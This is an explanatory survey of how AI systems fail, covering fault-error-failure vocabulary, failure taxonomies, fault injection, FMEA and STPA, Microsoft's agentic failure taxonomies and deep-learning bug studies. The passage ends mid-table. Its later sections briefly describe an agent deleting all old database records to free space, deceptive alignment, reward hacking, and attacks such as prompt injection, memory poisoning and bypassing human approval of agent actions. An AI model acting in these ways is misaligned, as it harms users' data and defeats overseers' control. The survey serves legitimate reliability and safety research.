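# How AI systems fail: failure taxonomies, fault injection and root-cause analysis

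## Faults, errors and failures when part of the system is learned

Failure analysis of AI systems is the study of how and why systems with a machine-learned component go wrong. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include a program that recognises pedestrians in camera images and a language model that drafts emails. Researchers classify failures, introduce faults on purpose to see what follows, and trace individual failures back to their origin. Much of their vocabulary predates modern machine learning and comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with computers people have to be able to rely on. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on common terms for that field in 1980.

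### The chain from fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an externally visible event in which the service a system delivers departs from what the system should do. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active only when it produces an error. That error may cause further errors as the computation continues, and a failure follows only if one of them reaches the boundary where users receive the service.

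In a hypothetical parcel depot, a camera photographs each label, a learned model reads the handwritten postcode, and ordinary code looks up the postcode and opens a chute. The people who labelled the training images had never seen a seven with a bar through it, and they marked several hundred barred sevens as fours. Those wrong training labels are the fault. They have no effect until a parcel for 2071 arrives with a barred seven and the model returns 2041. The wrong postcode in memory is the error. The code opens the chute for 2041, and the parcel leaves on the wrong lorry, which is the failure.

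The next parcel with a barred seven also carries a printed barcode. The code compares the two readings, uses the barcode and opens the right chute. The fault was active and produced an error, but the barcode masked the error and no failure followed. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may never become a failure. The system may contain redundancy, whether or not anyone planned it. Or the wrong value may never matter, because new data overwrites it or the service doesn't need it, as when a customer collects the parcel at the depot's counter. Masking can also hide a gradual loss of protection. If the barcode scanner breaks in March, the depot may only then discover a fault that had been active since the previous summer.

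The chain continues from one component to the next. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, labels its links activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation (failure to the next fault). The postcode model's failure is a fault inside the sorting system, and the depot's failure is an external fault for the shop that promised delivery on Tuesday. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the same rule to agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, read the results and decide the next step. A failure of the server behind a tool is an external fault for the agent.

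Not everyone uses the words in this order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which puts the error first and defines a fault as its manifestation in software. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, use "error" for an incorrect piece of source code and "fault" for the abnormal behaviour it produces. They would therefore call a wrong line of code an error, although it is a fault in the 2004 vocabulary. Recent work on agents mostly keeps the older order where it draws on dependable computing. For example, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define a fault as a candidate cause, an error as a deviation in state and a failure as a violation of what the task required.

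### What training changes

In 2019, Saria and Subbaswamy wrote in *Tutorial*, a short guide to reliable machine learning, that the field "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures". The chain above provides one, but several parts of it are hard to apply to a learned component.

Most obviously, a learned component can behave wrongly even when its code is correct. In an ordinary component, as Morovati and colleagues put it, developers encode the logic directly. In a learned one, they write a training procedure that derives a function from data, and the component then applies that function to inputs nobody has examined. Every line of the depot's software might pass review, and there could still be faults in the labels, the selection of data or the training settings. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also counts two kinds of fault that arise during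 operation: distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in training, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the model.

Training can hide faults in the training code. Andrej Karpathy's essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a programmer who enlarges a set of training images by mirroring them left to right but forgets to mirror the labels. The network may still work quite well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. According to the essay, a misconfigured network usually trains without throwing an exception but performs slightly worse than it should, and nobody can see the difference without a correct version for comparison.

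It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function rather than its written specification, since the specification may itself be faulty. They concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". Such disputes are marginal for conventional software but normal for learned components, because people tend to train a model where they cannot write down the right answer for every input. For example, no specification lists all the ways of writing a seven, so somebody has to judge whether a smudged one was legible. With agents, the problem extends to stored information. A conventional integrity check can confirm that an item in an agent's memory is unchanged, but Wang and colleagues point out that an unchanged item can still be false.

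Failures also have to be judged statistically. Suppose the depot accepts a model that reads 99.5% of postcodes correctly and handles 10,000 parcels a day. Fifty misreadings a day are then within the agreed limit, and no single one proves that anything is broken. The average would be the same whether the fifty were scattered at random or made up half of the hundred parcels that carry a barred seven. Saria and Subbaswamy warn of such concentrated errors in groups that the training data underrepresents, and recommend measuring performance on each group separately. The 2004 vocabulary has a suitable term, dependability failure, for when individual failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Applying it means judging the rate of failures rather than a single output, and somebody still has to choose the groups over which to compute that rate.

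Finally, many failures are silent, meaning that they raise no alarm, exception or other immediate signal. Older sources can use the term differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". Conventional systems also fail without a signal, as in silent data corruption, where hardware returns a wrong result that no built-in check reports. Learned components add to the problem because they return a well-formed answer to almost any input, so the depot's model will produce four digits even from a photograph of a coffee stain.

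A language model's wrong answer can be both well-formed and persuasive. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that had run continuously since March 2026. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the system expected news. The language model that read it next wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered this to the user as a routine digest, and every test passed. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70% were caught by a person looking at the output rather than by a test or a health check. Wu included only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, all from one system, so the figures describe how silent failures are discovered, not how common they are. The study also necessarily leaves out failures that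 were still unnoticed when it ended.

### Sorting failures into classes

A taxonomy is a set of named classes with a rule for deciding which class a case belongs to. Its author can fix the classes in advance or build them up from cases.

Avižienis and colleagues fixed their fault categories in advance. They describe every fault from eight viewpoints, such as whether it arose inside or outside the system, in hardware or in software, with or without malice. Each viewpoint has two possible values, which gives 256 combinations, and they judged 31 of these likely. A scheme of this kind lets engineers compare very different systems and classify faults that nobody has yet seen. However, a fault that fits none of the classes well may end up in one that explains little about it.

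Wu first sorted the incidents by the part of the system that had failed, but the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated parts, so Wu sorted them by mechanism instead. Each new incident went into an existing class if it matched; after two consecutive misfits, Wu added a class or split an existing one. This produced five classes, which did not change over the last nine incidents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a similar procedure on 170 silent failures in agentic systems and arrived at ten codes in three categories: omission, inadequacy and introduction. Classes built this way fit their source cases closely, but they also reflect how those cases were selected.

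In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. Wang and colleagues began with a fixed vocabulary for describing failed agent runs and tried it on 20 of them. They found 14 places where it did not fit and revised it before continuing.

Either kind of taxonomy is of little use if two people put the same case in different classes. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

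κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers sort 100 failures into "data" and "code". Each assigns 70 to data and 30 to code, and they agree on 80. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "data" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "code" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each had assigned 90 failures to data, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. Raw percentage agreement can therefore make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is when one class dominates.

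Kappa also depends on when the labellers measure it. In the study by Morovati and colleagues, three researchers independently judged whether each of 45 software projects was a machine-learning system. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labellers), was about 33%. After they met, settled their differences and repeated the labelling of 45 projects, it rose to 89.9%, and over all 300 projects it was 87.7%. The later figures reflect a rule that the three had come to share. Someone with only the written definitions might apply it differently, and the classes might not correspond to real differences in cause.

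### Introducing faults on purpose

Classification has to wait for failures to happen. Fault injection does not: an experimenter introduces a chosen fault and records what follows. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, developed the method on hardware, with a tool that injected faults at the pins of electronic components. They tried it on part of a railway interlocking system and on a communication system. The scheme that grew out of this work, which Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, set out in full, has four parts:

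- the faults to inject (F);
- the activating workload, meaning the inputs that the system processes during the test and that may wake the fault (A);
- the readouts that the experimenter records (R);
- the measures that the experimenter computes from all the runs together (M).

At the depot, F might be artificial smears on the camera image, and A might be a thousand recorded parcels. R would then be the postcode, the chute and any alarm for each parcel, and M would be the share of smears that end in a misrouted parcel. The experiment's fault model specifies which faults are injected, where, when and how often.

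During a run, the fault may never become active. If it does, the system may or may not detect the resulting error, and in either case it may or may not deliver correct service. The 1993 paper singles out runs in which the error went undetected but the service was still correct. These runs are hard to interpret because the error may still be hidden in the system, or some unobserved mechanism may have removed it.

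The survival rate depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose 600 of 1,000 smears miss the digits and have no effect, and the system copes with 300 of the remaining 400. It has then survived 90% of the injected faults but only 75% of those that produced an error. A short run makes detection look worse than it is, because an alarm that would have sounded a minute after the recording stopped counts as no alarm.

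All such results are conditional on a fault having occurred. If the system copes with 75% of active faults, four active faults a year lead to one expected failure, and 4,000 lead to 1,000. The rate of active faults has to come from observing the system in use, because the experiment cannot measure it. The experiment also cannot show by itself that the injected faults resemble real ones, a concern known as representativeness. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, argue that it makes more sense to compare the faults' consequences, so an artificial fault is a good stand-in if it produces the same errors as the real one, even when the faults themselves are very different.

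### Where an inquiry stops

An investigator traces a real failure by following the chain of causes backwards, and the chain has no natural beginning. The depot's parcel went astray because the model misread a seven. The model misread it because the training labels were wrong. The labels were wrong because the instructions to the labellers never mentioned barred sevens, and the instructions omitted them because nobody at the depot had looked at foreign handwriting. Removing any of these causes would have prevented the failure. The root cause is the one at which the investigator decides to stop, usually because it is something they can change. An engineer will stop at the labels and correct them, while an auditor may go on to examine how the depot commissions its data.

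The rule for where to stop tracing a failure back can change which step is identified as its cause. Wang and colleagues examined 88 failed runs from Who&When, a public collection in which human labellers had marked the decisive mistake in each run, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the earliest step at which the agents' state had deviated in a way that led to the failure. In 37 of the runs, this step came before the decisive mistake. They used a language model to read each run once, so the exact count is open to doubt. Some difference is expected even when both answers are correct, because the two definitions differ.

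There may also be no single cause to find. Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often stem from several faults present at the same time. Wu accounts for this by requiring three entries for every incident: a trigger that set it off, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that kept people from noticing. In the invented crisis at Hugging Face, fixing the logging bug would remove one source of false news, but the model could still generate a false story from another stray error page.

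### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these chains from different ends, and the kind of evidence they collect limits the question they can answer.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Lists drawn up by experts | Which failures do specialists consider possible? |
| Developers' bug records | Which mistakes do people make, and later repair, when they build learned components? |
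| Annotated logs of agent runs | At what point, and in what way, does a run go wrong? |
| Fault injection | What follows if a given fault occurs? |
| Measurements in production | How often do faults occur in real use? |
| Incident databases | Which failures have people noticed and reported? |
| Investigations of single failures | How did several causes combine in one case? |
| Tests of cause-finding methods | How often does a method name the right cause when the answer is already known? |
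| Comparisons across domains | Which failures recur in unrelated fields of use? |

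## Failure lists drawn up by experts

Before a system is in use, there are no failures to classify, so engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long asked people who know a design to write down how it could go wrong, while it is still easy to change. Two procedures for this have been applied to machine learning. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system function by function, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how the people and machines in a system control one another. Microsoft has also published its own expert lists and, unusually, revisited one after a year of testing.

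### Scoring failures one at a time

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the usual steps of an FMEA. The analysts list everything that the system has to do, and for each function they write down the ways in which it could go wrong. They then give every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

- severity, for how bad the effect would be;
- occurrence, for how likely the cause is;
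- detection, where a high score means that the existing checks would probably miss the failure.

Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the highest number, proposes a remedy and works downwards, and it repeats the exercise as the design changes. Two rows for the parcel depot might look like this:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
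|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a postcode, and a refrigerated medicine goes to the wrong town | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| The model misreads the service class, and an express parcel travels by ordinary post | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |

The depot would deal with the late express parcels first, although spoiled medicine is worse. That may be reasonable, since late parcels are more common and a team may prefer to prevent many small losses. But multiplying the scores can't justify the choice, because they are only ranks. An 8 is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is 1.6 times as bad. If the team skipped the number 8 and labelled its top three severity classes 9, 10 and 11, the scale would contain the same information, but the medicine row would score 189 and come first.

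*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) lists further oddities of the product. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some, such as 60 and 72, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. The effect of raising one score by a point also depends on the other two scores. Both 3×8×8 and 8×3×8 equal 192, but one more point of severity, the first factor, adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second.

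People who use the method reply that they don't rely only on the product of the scores. The trade magazine Quality Digest compares a failure mode scored 10×8×3 with one scored 3×8×10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. The car industry's older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that two industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group and the Verband der Automobilindustrie, removed the product from their joint handbook in April 2019. The handbook now uses a table to convert the scores into one of three priority levels, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

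A severity rule covers only failures that meet its threshold. The older rule would miss the medicine row, which has a severity of 8. The rule in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, an FMEA on exam fairness, would include it, because the analysts had to treat every failure with a severity above 7.

### How good are the lists?

A scoring rule can't rank a failure that the team never listed. Shebl and colleagues looked for such gaps at two English teaching hospitals, where separate teams had carried out FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They compared the FMEAs with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 reports that met their criteria, 13 described types of failure that the teams had foreseen. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure, which accounted for seven of the other nine reports.

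The scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of their failures to recur at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This discrepancy is weaker evidence than the missing doses. A reported failure that is absent from a list is clearly an omission, but hospital staff don't report everything that goes wrong, so the teams' estimates of frequency may have been closer to the truth than the database.

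The length of a list also varies widely between groups of analysts. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, reports that published FMEAs of radiosurgery contain between 86 and 409 failure modes. In published analyses, some groups act on the top 5% of their list and others on every item. Differences in equipment and scope presumably explain part of this variation, but a reader who sees only one list cannot tell how much a second team would have added.

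With a new AI system, occurrence is the hardest score to justify. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One researcher said of such risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". This uncertainty makes failure modes hard to rank. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but pursues others. It suggests that the cause is training that rewards outputs which trick human reviewers. It rates severity as catastrophic and detection as extremely low, but describes occurrence only as "low but non-zero".

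It concludes from this that the criticality is extreme, and that this justifies significant investment in further analysis. In the numerical version of the method, the conclusion would depend on the occurrence score, which is missing. If severity and detection are both 10, an occurrence of 3 gives 300 and an occurrence of 1 gives 100. A score of 100 would rank a catastrophe below the depot's late express parcels. The example is a reasonable argument for finding out more, but it contains no evidence about how likely the failure is.

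The practitioners in the 2022 interviews could divide a product into functions, or its development into steps, but several doubted that anyone could divide the model itself. One said that in a large model "the boundaries are not there anymore". Others asked how to analyse a general-purpose model that has no fixed use. They were also concerned about who takes part, because a team notices the harms that its members know about, and product teams are reluctant to spend time bringing in outsiders. They still strongly agreed that both FMEA and STPA would give useful structure to work that was often improvised. These were first impressions from 30 people with no expertise in safety engineering, after the interviewer had spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples.

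More recent proposals widen the search for failures instead of trying to fix the scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers failures in data, models, tools, human organisation and governance, as well as in planning and communication for systems made up of agents. It links each failure mode to typical causes, signals an operator could observe, and controls. Its entries include changes to an external tool's interface and unclear rules about whom to alert. A team that works through such a checklist is less likely to forget a whole area, but it would still have to discover specific problems itself, such as the fact that people in some countries write sevens with a bar.

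### When every part works as designed

FMEA starts from a function that goes wrong. STPA, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers harm that occurs when every component works as intended. STPA treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller, whether a person or a program, sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback from that process.

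The analysis has four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them. The losses need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness and loss of reputation. They then draw the control structure. Next, for each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, carry it out wrongly or carry it out at the wrong time. Finally, they work out how each unsafe control action could happen.

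Suppose the depot's model reports its confidence in each postcode, and parcels below a set threshold go to a human reader. On a busy evening the shift supervisor lowers the threshold to keep the belt moving. This is normally harmless, because the barcode check catches most misreadings. But the barcode scanner is out of order, and the supervisor's screen does not show it. The hazard is a parcel on a lorry that is not going to its address, and the unsafe control action is lowering the threshold while the scanner is down. The cause is missing feedback. The model, the threshold and the supervisor have all behaved as the depot intended. The depot could have planned for a broken scanner by blocking any change to the threshold until the scanner is working again.

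An FMEA could include the same case, but its row-by-row form doesn't prompt anyone to look for it. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on a text-to-image product. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated image-generation models of this kind, and then carried out an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages.

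| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| Use of the product by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but the match means little because the analysts did not try to make either list complete. Both methods turned up a filter that is meant to remove non-English text from the training data but also removes new English words. These words often originate in marginalised groups, so the product might be unable to depict what artists from those groups ask for. Only STPA turned up problems in how teams dealt with one another. In one case, the team responsible for ethical requirements delivered them too late for the product team to build the filters. In another, the product team never saw the image filter's results and so could not use them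 to adjust the model.

The comparison is not a clean test of the two methods. The paper's first author led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the next. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their results against published research and press reports, but not against failures of an actual product, and they acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not yet happened are hard to validate. The study does show that a person without detailed knowledge of a model can identify plausible and sometimes unfamiliar failures in a day or two of work.

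Later research has mostly applied STPA to new areas. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned it into a guideline for AI systems, called PHASE, after three case studies and a pilot with graduate students. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most capable AI models, where its use has only recently begun. One hazard in that analysis leads to the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, the system has to detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. Analysts can derive such a requirement by inverting the hazard, but applying it depends on measuring the model's actual capabilities, which is much harder.

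STPA takes a lot of labour, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help engineers write the unsafe control actions and their causes. The assistant then becomes another possible source of failure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this type and identifies hazards such as an unlogged call to the language model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report issued with unresolved validation errors. These hazards are possibilities derived from a diagram, which doesn't show how often they occur.

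### Microsoft's lists, from classifiers to agents

An organisation that tests many systems can pool its experience in a general list for others to use, as Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center did in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019). Their list has 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The intentional failures include contaminating the training data and reconstructing a model from its answers. The unintentional ones include distribution shift and reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want.

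The list divides failures by who or what caused them, not by what an observer would see. When the depot's model misreads a seven, the failure belongs in the first group if somebody altered the label and in the second if rain smudged it. The distinction matters to lawyers and security staff, for whom the list was partly intended. Seven of the 11 attacks involve no unauthorised access in the traditional sense, because the attacker uses the system as any customer could. Some entries are not failures as dependable computing defines the term. "Incomplete testing", for instance, is a practice that leaves faults undiscovered.

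The 2019 list drew heavily on published research, and its authors revised it after comments from 23 external partners and others. Microsoft later changed its development process so that engineers who build machine-learning systems check them against a catalogue of threats. A shared list is valuable largely for this kind of use, since engineers can check a system against it without knowing how common each item is.

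The taxonomy for agents followed in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* as a failure mode and effects analysis, although its entries contain descriptions, effects and sample scenarios instead of scores. Microsoft says the taxonomy draws on three sources: failures that its red team had found in the company's own agents, review by its research, security and product groups, and interviews with outside developers. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

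The taxonomy sorts failure modes in two ways. Security failures cost the system its confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures typically harm users or society. Novel modes occur only in agents, and existing ones are already familiar from other AI systems but matter more when an agent can act on its own. A count of the entries gives 27:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
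| Novel | 4, such as an organisation losing knowledge that it has delegated to agents | 6, such as a malicious agent posing as a legitimate one |
| Existing | 7, such as hallucinations and the amplification of bias | 10, such as false or malicious entries in an agent's memory |

Several of the scenarios involve no attacker. In one, an agent has to add entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the old ones. Bryan and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that it leaves out failures of the underlying language model unless the agent adds something new. They call cross-domain prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in outside material such as an email or a document, "potentially the most significant failure mode" for agents.

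Version 2.0 appeared in June 2026, after 12 months of red-team exercises against agents in actual use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories:

- compromised components in an agent's supply chain, such as plugins and tool descriptions;
- redirection of an agent's goal without full control of the agent;
- agents that claim a false identity or excessive permissions when dealing with other agents;
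- misleading visual content aimed at agents that operate a screen;
- material introduced early in a session that distorts later decisions;
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of how the agent is built.

Not all seven additions correct oversights in the first version. Goal redirection refines an existing category, agent compromise, and plugin abuse updates another. Some of the technology had also changed between versions. Agents that operate a screen had moved from research into production, and 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol were published in 2025. The experts of 2025 could hardly have described in detail attacks on products that were not yet widely used.

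Microsoft reports that the exercises confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others, but its announcement does not identify the falsified ones. The forecast about prompt injection was fairly accurate. Prompt injection remained the most reliable way for the red teams to gain a first foothold, and both it and the corruption of agents' memory occurred "at high frequency". However, the failure that the teams exploited most consistently was another from the 2025 list, the bypassing of human approval for an agent's actions. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about significance, not frequency. Early contamination of a session and disclosure of an agent's design, both new in version 2.0, also proved important in practice.

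The announcement does not say how many exercises or attempts lie behind "high frequency". Even exact numbers would show only what skilled attackers achieve when they choose the target and the method, not how often agents fail in ordinary work. Measuring that requires recorded cases, such as incident databases or the agent logs from which researchers built the MAST taxonomy. Using red teams as a source also affected the evidence available for the second version. All seven new categories concern attacks or information that helps an attacker. A red-team exercise could not confirm or refute the loss of knowledge within an organisation, which the 2025 list illustrates with a company that can no longer produce its own accounts, because that loss would develop too slowly.

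## Bugs recorded by developers, and artificial copies of them

Developers who build learned components leave public records of their mistakes when they ask for help on forums, report problems in shared projects and save each correction alongside the code it replaced. These records contain faults, or bugs, that somebody actually made, whereas an expert list contains failures that specialists consider possible. They also help with fault injection, because researchers who know what mistakes people make can produce many artificial copies of those mistakes.

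### A catalogue of 375 faults

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) catalogues faults in deep learning programs, which train neural networks with many layers. The programs it covers use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, which are frameworks (software libraries that supply the building blocks of a network). Later researchers have used the catalogue both to label faults and to design artificial ones.

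The team read 1,059 records, of which 477 were discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other 582 were problem reports, proposed changes and saved corrections from GitHub, where programmers share code. In a trial sample of 100 GitHub records, 97 were irrelevant, mostly because they dealt with ordinary programming mistakes. The team therefore kept only GitHub records that contained at least one of 105 telltale words, such as "layer" or "train". Even after this filtering, only 149 of the 1,059 records described a fault specific to deep learning.

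The team then interviewed 20 developers, half of them researchers and half practitioners, for an average of 37 minutes each. The interviews added 226 mentions of faults, which brought the total to 375. Three-fifths of these are problems that the developers remembered, so the total is not a count of broken programs.

The taxonomy has five top categories and, at its lowest level, 92 specific types of fault, which the team calls leaves.

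| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | A team builds a network with twice as many layers as it needs, and a shallower one works better |
| Tensors and inputs | A developer swaps the rows and columns of a tensor, the array of numbers on which a network operates |
| Training | A developer picks a poor learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the network, and loses up to 10–15% in accuracy |
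| GPU usage | A program refers to the wrong graphics processor |
| API | A developer leaves out a call to one of the framework's functions, or puts it in the wrong place |

Training is the largest category. It includes the parcel depot's mislabelled sevens.

The labelling took six rounds, and the team stopped when a round produced no new groups of faults. The sixth round still added 13 new leaves, after 21 in the fifth, so more reading would probably have added others. The 92 leaves are therefore best treated as a large sample of the possible mistakes.

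To check the result, the team asked 21 other developers whether they had encountered the faults in each of 15 groups. For 13 of the groups, at least half of them had. The largest share, 95%, had encountered problems with training data. Of those developers, 61% called the problems critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to fix. Tensors of the wrong shape had affected 67%, but 71% of those developers said they took little effort to fix. The survey shows that developers recognise the groups, but it does not measure how often each fault occurs, because someone who had encountered a fault once gave the same answer as someone who encountered it every week.

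### What people don't post

Of the 92 leaves, 27 came only from the interviews. The two sources also differ sharply in which faults they contain most often:

| Fault | Mentions on GitHub and Stack Overflow | Mentions in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong use of the framework's functions | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preparation of the data | 11 | 22 |
| Poorly chosen network structure | 1 | 15 |
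| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |

Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers usually can't solve a training problem by asking on a forum. A tensor of the wrong shape typically stops the program with an error message, which the developer can paste into a post. When a network has too little training data, the program runs to the end but the network performs badly, and other forum users can't supply the missing data. Interviewees who often answer questions on Stack Overflow agreed that the questions there don't entirely represent developers' problems, and one described the forum and professional work as "two worlds, completely different worlds".

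The interviews are also biased. The team found 12 of the 20 interviewees through personal contacts, and the interviewers asked directly about training data and network structure, which will have prompted some of the answers. The exact counts therefore mean little, but the fact that a fault came up 14 times in the interviews and never in 1,059 written records is good evidence of a gap in the records.

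Inclusion rules also explain some of the differences between studies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, sorted 175 bugs into seven root causes. They found one of these, confusion about how TensorFlow carries out computations, only on Stack Overflow. Humbatova's team did not find it, probably because they had excluded tutorials and toy programs, where beginners make such mistakes. They estimated that 79 of their 92 leaf categories had no equivalent in the 2018 scheme, though a scheme with seven classes is bound to be less detailed.

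*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reused existing bug classes, some adapted from a 1984 book on software testing. This suited its aim of comparing bug patterns across five frameworks rather than discovering new types. *Bugs in Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Morovati and colleagues, 2023) had a more practical aim and collected 100 faults that other researchers could reproduce. Such faults are scarce. The 2023 study could reproduce only 3.48% of the GitHub issues and 2.93% of the Stack Overflow posts that involved deep-learning faults, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025).

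All four studies concern people who build and train networks themselves. Someone who builds an application on another company's language model doesn't choose layers or set a learning rate, so much of the taxonomy doesn't apply. A badly worded prompt also doesn't clearly fit any of its five categories. The rule that excludes ordinary programming mistakes would leave out some important cases too, such as the logging bug behind the invented crisis at Hugging Face.

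### Making faults to order

Real faults are hard to collect, so researchers also make their own. Mutation testing began in the 1970s as a way to check the tests for conventional software. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score, and a low score suggests the tests would miss real faults too. The method assumes that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so that small changes resemble their mistakes. It also assumes that tests that detect small faults will detect most complicated ones.

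*DeepMutation* (2018) was an early attempt to apply the idea to neural networks. Some of its mutation operators, the rules that make the changes, altered the training data or the training program, while others altered an already trained network. Humbatova and colleagues compared the operators then available with their taxonomy and found matches for only 6 of its 92 leaves. None of the operators that alter a trained network matched anything developers had reported. Those operators are more like hardware faults that flip bits in a model's numbers.

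DeepCrime, a tool from the same research group, starts from real mistakes instead. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime's designers proposed 35 operators and implemented 24. They based the operators on the 2019 taxonomy and the data behind the studies by Zhang's and Islam's teams. In Ahmed and colleagues' list, five of the 24 change the training data, for example by replacing labels or deleting examples of rare classes. Four change general settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The others change parts of the network or the training procedure, such as the loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is.

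It is harder to tell whether a test has killed a learned mutant. Training involves random choices, so the same program and data can produce a slightly different network each time. *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* (Jia, Zhong and colleagues) cites an experiment in which the accuracy of identical training runs differed by around 10%. A mutant may therefore score slightly worse than the original by chance, so the experimenter trains both several times and counts the mutant as killed only if the difference in scores is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

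An engineer at the depot might want to know whether the test photographs would reveal wrong labels in the training data. The mutation operator replaces a chosen share of the labels with wrong ones. The engineer trains the model five times with correct labels, five times with 1% wrong and five times with 10% wrong, and measures its accuracy on the test photographs after each run.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy in five runs (%) | Mean (%) |
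|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5, 99.4, 99.6, 99.5, 99.5 | 99.50 |
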